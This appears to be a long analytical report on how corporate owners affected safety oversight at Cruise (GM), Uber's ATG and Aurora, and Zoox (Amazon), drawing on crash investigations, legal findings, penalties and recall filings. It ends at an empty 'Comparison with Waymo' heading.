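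At 12:40 p.m. the safety and engineering teams asked the leaders whether to ground the fleet until engineers could make the cars better at detecting a person underneath or very close by. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused, arguing that the cars' overall record didn't justify a shutdown. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". They had some grounds for this, since Cruise counted it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The leaders closed the war room that evening, less than a day after the crash. But the fault could recur whenever a car hit somebody lying in the road, and a month later Cruise recalled its whole fleet to fix it. The safety staff could report the risk, but the executives responsible for the taxi service could overrule them.

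NHTSA also requires written reports, which must cover what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. He sent it to lawyers who did know, but they did not add it. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues whether there was any news. One replied that there was none, meaning about the woman's medical condition, but the paralegal thought the answer covered the whole crash and filed the same account again. The 30-day report, filed on 3 November, was the first to include the fact that the car had pulled the woman forward. Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, called for this addition after speaking to GM. Another Cruise lawyer thought it unnecessary because a recall notice would soon give the same information, but GM urged it again and Cruise added it.

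### What the lawyers found, and what they left out

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended its permit. The firm represented Cruise, its holding company and GM. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of 3 October and shown it clearly to city officials, which suggests that it was not trying to hide the footage.

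This finding about intent needs some caution. The lawyers interviewed no regulators. Some former staff, including two remote operators whose earlier statements suggested they had noticed the car moving, declined to talk or did not reply after Cruise laid them off. A forensic search of Wood's computer did not establish which video the DMV had seen.

A year later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge. It was charged with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel's conclusion now looks generous, though the charge doesn't strictly contradict it, because the law firm relied mainly on the spoken briefings and the charge concerned a written report.

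The lawyers also said they had not assessed the safety of Cruise's cars or its safety processes, because engineers were better placed to do so. But Exponent's engineers excluded Cruise's safety systems and culture from their study. The NTSB did examine Uber's safety systems and culture after the Tempe crash. The Cruise investigations covered in great detail how the company talked about an accident, but included little about how it had decided that its cars were ready.

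The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* how little the report included about GM. The lawyers quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but said nothing about GM's internal discussions, and they gave no names, quotations or citations for GM's advice on the 30-day report. They stated in a footnote, without supporting evidence, that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". This suited GM, which was a client, because a parent that directs its subsidiary's operations is more exposed to blame and lawsuits. The statement may well be true, since Mathews's interviews also support it, but the lawyers' assertion adds little evidence.

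Smith also thought the conclusions were too gentle about Cruise's dealings with the press, which he believed became intentional deception at some point. The lawyers' own evidence supports him, since it shows that Cruise's leaders learned the public account was incomplete, discussed whether to correct it, and chose not to. He also objected to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hid even the number of cameras on the car.

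### Did GM push too hard or supervise too little?

GM's need for revenue may have led Cruise to expand before it was ready. The projections and mounting losses fit this explanation, as does the fact that launch reviews became less strict as the San Francisco fleet grew from 70 cars at the end of 2022 to a peak of 400. Revenue and mileage are also the kind of easily measured targets that draw managers' effort away from safety. But the people who described the change in the reviews blamed Vogt and his race with Waymo, and did not describe orders from GM. If Vogt had never sold the company, he might have competed with Waymo in the same way, perhaps with less money.

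The other explanation is that GM supervised Cruise too little. GM controlled Cruise's board, received reports of every major incident and employed a head of product safety who spoke regularly to Cruise's leaders. Yet it let Vogt decide which safety measures he could relax and let Cruise's executives decide what to tell regulators. The GM directors almost certainly had the reporting system that Delaware's courts expect of a board, but a board can receive mileage figures and incident reports without checking whether a launch review was honest.

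The 30-day report is the best evidence that closer supervision would have helped, since GM wanted the dragging in it and at least one of Cruise's own lawyers didn't. But the timing makes this evidence much weaker. Bleich was acting on GM's advice around 1 November. By then, Forbes had reported the dragging on 6 October, and on 24 October the DMV had suspended Cruise's permit over it and Vogt had described it on the company's blog. Any competent lawyer would have advised Cruise to include it at that point. GM's advice in November doesn't show that GM would have insisted on disclosure on 3 October, when it was still a choice.

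Neither Mathews nor Quinn Emanuel says when GM learned of the dragging, though the date would help a great deal in judging GM's role. If Cruise followed its usual practice of reporting major incidents, GM's managers heard about the crash early in October. If they also heard about the dragging and kept quiet for weeks, GM shared in the failure. If Cruise kept it from them, GM's supervision was too weak to catch the worst accident in Cruise's history.

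Both explanations could be right. A parent company can press for revenue while paying little attention to how its subsidiary earns it, and the subsidiary's manager will probably respond by expanding. But the evidence for weak supervision is stronger. Several sources describe GM's approach as hands-off, and GM changed it as soon as the crisis began. The evidence that GM's demands caused Cruise to cut corners consists of investor targets and the recollections of a few anonymous employees.

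### New managers and penalties

The DMV's suspension order cited the cars' behaviour around pedestrians and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging. That morning Vogt phoned the DMV's director and pleaded unsuccessfully for the permit. He later called the attempt a "Hail Mary". Within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems. Vogt resigned later that month, and his co-founder Dan Kan resigned the next day.

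GM then took charge. Craig Glidden, its top lawyer, became co-president of Cruise, and other GM executives took over much of Cruise's work with regulators and the press. In December, Cruise announced that nine people had left over the response to the crash, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise also laid off about 900 people, 24% of its staff. The layoffs hurt safety because some of those who left had seen what happened on the night of the crash. "There's a lot of stuff lost now that people will never know," a former employee told Mathews.

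Cruise appointed Steve Kenner, who had run automotive safety at Ford, as its first chief safety officer. Kenner could veto any step in the return to the roads, even putting manually driven cars on the street. GM's head of product safety joined all his meetings with NHTSA. Cruise had lost most of its operating autonomy, but its safety staff was more independent than when Vogt and West could refuse to ground the fleet.

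Granting Kenner a veto was easy at this time, however. *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that GM had cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and that the three executives then running the company said they were in no rush to return. Cruise announced in May 2024 that it would begin testing in Phoenix with human drivers ready to take over. Mathews describes Kenner's power but doesn't mention him using it against GM's wishes.

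Cruise's fines were small compared with its losses. California's utilities commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA's *Consent Order* added $1.5 million, after Cruise had checked its past crash reports and amended four of them. The criminal case cost another $500,000 in November 2024. The total was about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise lost every seven hours in 2023. Cruise also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

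The conditions attached to the fines were more demanding. Cruise had to give NHTSA a plan to improve its reporting and meet the agency every quarter for two years, with an optional third year, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company meets its terms. The agreement runs for three years, Claims Journal reported. It requires a safety compliance programme and annual reports to the US Attorney, according to RetailWire's *GM's Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024).

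The permit suspension did more to change Cruise than all the fines. It immediately shut down the California taxi service, against the wishes of Cruise's managers, and led GM to replace them. As predicted, oversight remained effective where GM had no power to cancel it, but it depended on good information. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, so Cruise might have kept its permit if that movement had stayed secret.

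### What remained after the closure

GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, weeks after the agreement with prosecutors, and kept the technology for its system that assists human drivers. Kenner's veto had covered relaunching a taxi fleet, which GM no longer planned to do.

About half of Cruise's remaining staff lost their jobs, but that total does not show how many safety specialists stayed. Those who judged whether a car could operate without a driver may have been especially likely to lose their jobs, because GM had less need for that work. Cruise's records of millions of driverless miles, its simulator and its database of incidents could be useful for testing a driver-assistance system. Its safety arguments would transfer less well, because a driver-assistance system relies on the driver to notice a person under the car, and the difficult question becomes whether the driver is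 paying attention.

When GM gave up on the taxis, it no longer needed California's driverless permits, which had been the main outside check on Cruise's technology. The permits don't apply to a system that a human driver supervises, so GM can put the technology into its ordinary cars without the approval that Cruise lost in 2023. NHTSA can still order recalls. The basic two-year term of NHTSA's consent order with Cruise ran out around September 2026, while Cruise's agreement with prosecutors was due to last until November 2027, nearly three years after GM gave up on the taxis.

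## Accident investigations: Uber's self-driving unit before and after its sale to Aurora

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), was involved in two acquisitions. In August 2016 Uber bought Otto, a startup that fitted trucks with self-driving equipment, and put Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work. Aurora agreed to buy ATG four years later, after a fatal crash, a federal investigation and a long series of repairs.

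Little evidence shows how Otto affected ATG's safety norms. The most suggestive episode came in December 2016, when the unit began testing in San Francisco without a state permit. Levandowski argued that the permit rule didn't apply because a person sat ready to take over. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. But Uber's managers backed him, and Uber had fought local taxi rules for years before it bought Otto, so he may have fitted in without changing much. Uber fired him in May 2017, during a trade secrets lawsuit. ATG decided that autumn to put one person in each test car instead of two, and the NTSB's short history of the unit doesn't mention Otto.

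### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an ATG test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with ATG's driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. Full braking would have stopped it in about two seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did during those 5.6 seconds.

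| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
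| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although ATG's staff knew that people did this. The company trained its operators for it, operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

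The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but for one second it took no action and gave the operator no warning. ATG had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown before hitting the woman at 39 mph.

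The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which ATG switched off whenever its system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its brake switched on, varying the woman's movements each time. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard Volvo either avoided a crash dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, ATG had changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, so it could probably have done the same work before the crash.

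### One operator and few checks

ATG relied on the safety driver to catch whatever the software missed, but on this trip she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

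The investigators also blamed ATG. People are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency, and ATG had recently removed a safeguard against it. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other taking notes on a laptop. ATG then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person. ATG told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this trade-off, since a manager can easily count cars on the road but can't count the crashes that a second person prevents.

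Every ATG car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, so ATG could have checked on its operators. ATG said that managers reviewed the video at random, but it had no record of how often. It admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. ATG fired nine and retrained nine. Catching that many operators with so few checks should have prompted ATG to check more. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

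ATG had a list of core values that described its philosophy instead of a formal safety plan. The NTSB found that weak risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and the lack of any defence against complacency contributed to the death, and called these failings "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also faulted Arizona for letting companies test cars on its roads without applying for approval.

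### Repairs under Uber

ATG stopped all road testing the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review alongside its own. It gave investigators a full set of data and a replay of what the sensors had detected, and was more open than Cruise was with its regulators in 2023. When ATG resumed testing on 20 December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

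By then ATG had changed the software to keep a person's earlier positions when it reclassified them, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake hard even if braking would only make a collision less severe. It had also removed action suppression and kept Volvo's emergency braking system active. In ATG's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

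ATG also put two people back in each car. A new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. No one could spend more than four hours a shift in that seat. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop. According to The Nation Thailand, Uber also said it had formed an "independent safety review board", although a board that Uber appoints is not outside oversight in the sense used here.

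The NTSB could confirm some of these changes. ATG's records showed that it was now fully following the drug-testing policy it had neglected before the crash, which is better evidence of a changed culture than creating a new department. Even so, the NTSB concluded only that the changes had begun to address the failings.

Finally, ATG published more about safety, filing its first voluntary safety report with NHTSA in November 2018. Laing reported that Nat Beuse, ATG's head of safety, described the August 2020 version as a "complete update". NHTSA did not require or evaluate these reports. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, the NTSB's Ensar Becic said that some companies' reports were detailed and others were "marketing brochures". Only 23 of the 66 companies with California testing permits had filed one, so ATG was doing more than most of its rivals, at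 a time when it badly needed to restore its reputation.

### A rare rating from the NTSB

The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations. In December 2019, it wrote to ATG's chief executive, recommending that ATG finish its safety management system and saying that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days" (NTSB, 2019). ATG had told investigators that it expected to finish the system by 2024.

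The NTSB later gave ATG's response its "Exceeds Recommended Action" rating. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, explained the decision in an interview published by Aurora (2021). He said ATG had worked openly with regulators to learn from its mistakes, had set up the safety management system, and had promoted such systems to the rest of the industry. ATG probably received the "exceeds" rating because of this promotion, since the NTSB had asked it only to make changes within the company. Sumwalt said that only five other highway safety recommendations had received the rating since 2010.

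Aurora was not a neutral publisher of this praise, but the judgement was Sumwalt's, and he had also signed the letter to ATG. He praised ATG's cooperation and its work on a programme, but gave no figures on whether the cars had become safer.

The date of the decision is uncertain, and it affects how much credit Aurora deserves. The interview, published in June 2021, described the recommendation as recently closed, but NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as 26 April 2024. A 2021 rating would cover work done almost entirely under Uber, because Aurora had owned ATG for only a few months, while a 2024 rating could also take into account three years of Aurora's ownership. The earlier date seems more likely for the rating, because the chairman was already explaining it in 2021. If so, the rating provides very little evidence about whether the programme lasted.

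### The sale

By 2020 ATG was spending roughly $500 million a year and was due to run out of money by the end of 2021, according to Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*. SoftBank, the venture capital firm Benchmark and other Uber investors had privately urged the company to rethink its self-driving plans. The sale, announced in December 2020, valued Aurora at $10 billion. Uber gave up ATG and $400 million for a 26% stake in Aurora. It also got two seats on Aurora's board, one for its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and Aurora promised to launch its cars on Uber's ride-hailing network.

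The buyer was the smaller company. *Uber ditches AV division in deal with Aurora Technologies* (Carey, 2020) reported that Uber would transfer 1,200 employees to Aurora, which had 600, though Tech Brew gave 1,200 as ATG's peak headcount and expected Aurora to roughly double in size. ATG was losing its richer owner, whereas an acquired startup usually gains a parent with more to lose. After the sale, Uber's direct loss from a fatal crash would generally be limited to the value of its Aurora shares and any damage to its reputation. Uber still stood to gain from an early launch, and it now had a vote on the board of Aurora, the company that would decide when to launch.

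### What Aurora kept

Beuse is the clearest example of someone who stayed. He ran safety at ATG in 2020, and Aurora made him its chief safety officer in April 2023. Aurora co-founder Drew Bagnell had also worked at ATG earlier. Nobody has published a count of how many of ATG's safety staff moved to Aurora or how long they stayed, so Beuse's career can't show what happened to the whole department.

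Of ATG's procedures, the safety case is the easiest to trace to Aurora. Uber's 2018 safety report set out five principles: a self-driving vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora based the safety case framework it published in August 2021 on the same five. Aurora was also familiar with safety management systems by then, since its interviewer asked Sumwalt about risk management as one of their four parts. It is harder to tell what happened to ATG's daily routines, such as the attention cameras, the four-hour limit and the right of any employee to ask for a halt. These routines matter most because ATG's daily practice was not reasonable in 2018, even though its written rules were.

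The crash, the suspension in Arizona and the investigation prompted these reforms before the sale, so the case can show only whether reforms last under a new owner, and it is imperfect evidence even of that. Aurora already had a reputation for patience, and Tech Brew contrasted its gradual testing with Uber's rush to get cars on the road. If Aurora has been careful since the sale, that may reflect its own habits rather than ATG's reforms. Aurora also chose to launch trucks before cars, which made ATG's work on pedestrians in cities less central and its management methods more central.

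A sale to a buyer in a hurry would have tested the safety reforms harder. So would a few more years under Uber, where money was running out and the reforms might have faded even without a change of owner.

### The safety case as a release gate

Aurora's most important check before a release is its own safety case. The company breaks the claim that a truck is safe enough into smaller claims, gathers evidence for each, and calls the case "closed" when it judges the evidence complete. Each use needs a separate case, so one for a particular truck and route doesn't automatically cover a different truck. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora would need a closed case for its new International trucks before they could haul freight without an observer.

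ATG had nothing like Aurora's safety case in 2017, when it could remove the second operator as an "operational decision". A company that must write down why a change is safe will find it harder to overlook a safeguard that the change removes. But Aurora both writes its safety case and decides when it is finished. The NTSB notes that no federal rule requires companies to manage safety risks in a set way when they test automated vehicles on public roads.

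On 1 May 2025 Aurora announced that its trucks were carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody behind the wheel. An observer rode in the sleeping compartment, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Less than three weeks later Aurora moved the observer into the driver's seat. Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for the change because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said in a statement quoted in Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts 'Observers' Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks*. The system would still do the driving, but the observer could now intervene.

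Urmson disagreed with the request, writing, "We are confident this is not required to operate the truck safely" (Insurance Journal, *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat*, 2025). The change came days after another co-founder, Sterling Anderson, left for GM, though Axios (2025) reported no connection between the two.

The episode shows that a closed safety case settles little when another company has something to lose, but it doesn't show that Aurora's safety case was wrong. Paccar did not publish a critique of Aurora's software, and may have been worried about its own parts or its liability. Paccar could insist because Aurora depended on it for trucks, whereas nobody outside ATG could object when ATG removed the second operator.

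Paccar's influence ended when Aurora no longer depended on it. Aurora bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering firm Roush to fit them with its equipment. In July 2026 it launched these second-generation trucks, which don't need a person in the cab. That same month Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said his company had no plans to take the driver out, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Paccar does accept empty cabs on private roads, where some of its Peterbilt trucks use technology from Aurora's rival Kodiak to run without people. The two companies still disagreed about public roads, but Aurora could go ahead without Paccar's consent because it had found another truck maker. It would have had much more trouble replacing a regulator.

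### Aurora's record in late 2026

Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reported Aurora's claim that by January 2026 its trucks had driven 250,000 miles autonomously without a collision that it attributed to its system. Observers were in the cabs for most of that period, and the claim excludes collisions that Aurora blames on others. ATG could have made a similar claim before the Tempe crash. In the preceding 18 months, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but other vehicles hit the test car in 33 of them and vandals caused two more.

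Aurora's trucks have driven 250,000 miles without a collision, which is not yet enough to show whether they are less likely than human drivers to kill someone. When a fleet has had no collisions in n miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is about 3/n. For Aurora, that limit is one collision every 83,000 miles, while human-driven trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles.

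That will change if Aurora grows as planned. It had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026), and the freight company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 vehicles that use Aurora's system. Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026), and Roush aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by then (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). If each of the 200 trucks drove 100,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 20 million miles annually, about 45 times Aurora's total up to June.

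Countable targets like these encouraged ATG to put one person in each car. Aurora also has a revenue forecast to meet. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that in October Aurora told investors to expect 2027 revenue 150% above the level of late 2026. ATG's reforms have survived the sale at least in Aurora's safety leadership and the design of its safety case, but Aurora has not yet had to use them to hold back a large fleet that customers were waiting for.

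In August 2026, California gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test self-driving trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules behind the permits repealed. While those rules stand, they are a new outside check on Aurora, which needs the state's permission to test its trucks in California even if it believes its safety case is complete.

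## Regulatory filings: Zoox under Amazon

None of Zoox's known collisions has been as serious as the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, so the public record on Zoox comes mainly from its regulatory filings. These filings give a good account of what went wrong with its cars and how fast it fixed them, but they contain almost nothing about Amazon.

### Amazon as an owner

In 2020 Amazon promised that Zoox would stay a standalone business under its existing leaders, and Aicha Evans was still chief executive when she spoke to the podcast Masters of Scale (2026). She said that Amazon provided money, computing power and plenty of advice, and that when something goes badly, Amazon asks why and what Zoox is doing about the bottleneck. She rated Amazon "maybe an eight and a half out of 10" as an owner.

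A chief executive is unlikely to criticise her employer on a podcast, so the score means little. Her remark that "There's always a decision-maker and a boss" is more useful, because it qualifies the promise of a standalone business. She didn't name the boss or discuss whether Amazon had ever overruled Zoox on a launch. Much more is publicly known about GM's control of Cruise's board.

Amazon has been a patient investor in Zoox. In July 2026, six years after the purchase, Zoox was still carrying passengers for free, whereas GM gave up on Cruise's taxis after eight years. This patience removes one source of pressure to launch, the startup's fear of running out of cash. But Evans gave no figure for Amazon's overall spending or for the part that goes to safety.

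### Who writes the filings

| Filing | Who writes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall report | The manufacturer | It decides that its product has a safety defect |
| Crash report | The company | A crash covered by a standing order from NHTSA |
| Exemption | The company applies; NHTSA decides and sets conditions | The company wants to use a vehicle that doesn't meet a federal standard |
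| State permit | The company applies; the state decides | The company wants to test cars or carry passengers on the state's roads |

In all four, the company supplies most of the facts, and Cruise's crash reports left out the most important one. A Zoox recall also differs from an ordinary car recall because Zoox owns every vehicle it has built, so it has no customers to notify and no dealers to do the repairs. Zoox sends new software to the fleet, and the recall report formally records the fault and the repair.

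### The dispute over self-certification

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Several of those standards assume a human driver who needs a brake pedal, mirrors and windscreen wipers. Zoox certified its robotaxi even though it has no driver's controls.

- 30 June 2022: Zoox certified the vehicle, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023).
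- 6 September 2022: NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain the basis for its certification. Zoox (2022) replied on 7 November.
- 3 March 2023: NHTSA opened a formal inquiry.
- December 2024: After inspecting two vehicles, NHTSA sent Zoox a report that listed "multiple noncompliances", as InsideEVs later reported.
- 5 June 2025: Zoox applied for an exemption to run a demonstration service.
- 4 August 2025: NHTSA granted it, on condition that Zoox charged no fares.
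- 22 August 2025: Zoox applied for a second exemption, to run a commercial service.
- 31 July 2026: The commercial exemption took effect, to last two years.

In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It also told NHTSA that it would keep its robotaxis on the road while the agency considered the request. NHTSA regarded Zoox as an outlier for certifying such a vehicle itself when it could have sought an exemption.

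The filings don't show whether Amazon encouraged this. Zoox wrote that it had planned "from the beginning" to design a vehicle that met the standards. If so, the plan predated the purchase. But Zoox certified the vehicle two years after the purchase, when Amazon could have told it to wait. GM had restrained Cruise in a similar case involving the shuttle with no steering wheel.

The dispute was more about who decides than about danger. NHTSA eventually concluded that the robotaxi was as safe as an equivalent vehicle that met the waived standards, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). California's permit for the robotaxi also relied on Zoox's certification, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*. A single judgement by the company therefore helped it pass both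 a federal and a state check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that officials in California and Nevada later received the critical inspection report.

### What the exemptions require

The demonstration exemption gave NHTSA much more control over Zoox than it had before. NHTSA's letter (2025) set 28 conditions. Zoox could run no more than 50 of the cars at once until it had submitted a month of data and discussed it with the agency. It had to report any crash or injury within one business day, and any unexpected lane departure within five. Every month it had to list events such as hard braking, unplanned help from remote staff and lost connections, along with the miles each car had driven. NHTSA could suspend or revoke the exemption at its discretion.

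The commercial exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Under the exemption, NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). Vimal (2026) reported that Zoox planned to start charging fares in Las Vegas in August.

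Amazon can't cancel these conditions, so this outside oversight should survive a sale. But the conditions apply only because Zoox's vehicle lacks conventional equipment such as pedals and mirrors. Waymo doesn't need this exemption because it adds its equipment to conventional cars. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) pointed out that NHTSA also acknowledged in the ruling that its authority over self-driving systems is limited. The agency is still developing its first performance standards for them. Meanwhile, it is rewriting the old standards for brakes, wipers and mirrors, and it expects that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. If the exemptions end before the performance standards are in place, Zoox will be freed from its most demanding oversight without having done anything to earn that.

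### Five recalls

Zoox numbers its recalls by year. The 2025 recalls run from 25-01 to 25-04, and the smoke recall in July 2026 is 26-01.

| Recall reported | Vehicles | Trigger | Defect | Days from trigger to full fix | Response before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | 258 | Motorcycles ran into the back of two test cars, April 2024 | Braked hard without need | 197 | Interim measures |
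| 25 April 2025 | 270 | Collision with a car in Las Vegas, 8 April | Wrongly predicted that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going | 9 | All driverless service paused; slower areas resumed after two days |
| 22 May 2025 | 270 | Scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco, 8 May | Could lose track of a person lying beside the car | 13 | All driverless service paused until the fix |
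| 22 December 2025 | 332 | Robotaxi stopped in front of an oncoming lane, 26 August | Crossed lane lines near intersections | 115 | No pause reported; partial fix on 7 November |
| 8 July 2026 | 105 | Robotaxi drove into a fire scene, 20 June | Failed to detect heavy smoke | 25 | Interim measures to avoid fire scenes; no pause reported |

The braking fault did the most harm. NHTSA found that it contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox took interim steps the day after the first motorcycle crash, but the full fix took more than six months. Every affected driverless vehicle was running new software by the November before Zoox filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025).

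Zoox responded much faster in Las Vegas. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how the company stopped all its driverless cars after a collision that injured nobody. Two days later, simulations indicated that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, so Zoox resumed service in areas with lower speed limits. It built a software fix the next day, tested it, and put it through what it calls a "safety clearance process" before updating the fleet.

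The San Francisco case closely resembles Cruise's. After the scooter rider fell, the robotaxi started moving again without tracking the rider on the ground beside it. It didn't touch the rider, whose only injuries were minor and came from the original collision. Even so, Zoox grounded every driverless car for 13 days, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Cruise's leaders had refused to ground theirs after the dragging. Zoox's decision is the best evidence in the filings of a healthy safety culture under Amazon, though Zoox lost no fares by pausing and had already seen Cruise lose its permit.

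Zoox handled the lane-crossing fault less well. Between late August and early December 2025, it identified 62 occasions when a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). In some cases, the vehicle could stop in front of oncoming traffic. The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, sudden changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. There were no crashes, but the fleet seems to have kept driving for nearly four months with a fault Zoox knew about.

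In the smoke case, an empty robotaxi entered a fire scene with no cones around it, braked hard and had to reverse with guidance from remote staff. Zoox found no similar events. The first version of Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) came out a week before the new software.

Zoox paused its service after both of the spring 2025 collisions but did not report a pause for the two later faults. It may have judged those faults less urgent because they had caused no collision. A pause would probably also have been more disruptive by then, because Zoox was running a larger public service. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. If Zoox keeps its fleet running after a collision now that it can charge fares, that would be better evidence of commercial pressure.

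### Why a company files more recalls

Zoox may plausibly have issued five recalls in 16 months because its software was bad, because its cars were driving more, or because it had become more willing to report faults.

Zoox has recalled its cars for five different faults, and a better system would have had fewer. But it hasn't had to recall them twice for the same fault, which suggests its fixes have worked so far.

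More driving also uncovers more faults, because a car only occasionally encounters a burning building or a scooter rider on the ground. The number of vehicles in each recall is a poor guide to how much Zoox was driving. The 332 vehicles recalled in December 2025 included test cars with safety drivers, while the 105 recalled in July 2026 were all driverless robotaxis, so the lower figure doesn't mean the fleet shrank.

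The dates give the clearest support for the view that Zoox became readier to report faults. Zoox reported the braking fault 126 days after fixing it. It reported the Las Vegas fault eight days after the fix, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025). The next two reports came one day and three days after the fix, and the smoke report came seven days before it. Federal law discourages reporting before a fix, because a manufacturer that has reported a defect may not put more vehicles or equipment with that defect into commerce until it has fixed them.

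NHTSA deserves some of the credit for Zoox's recalls. Zoox described them as voluntary, but the agency had been investigating the hard braking since 2024 and was already discussing the lane crossings with the company. The exemption's requirement that Zoox report unexpected lane departures had also taken effect three weeks before the first one in the recall. Claims Journal reported that the smoke recall followed a July 2026 letter in which NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told driverless-car developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency workers.

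### Comparison with Waymo

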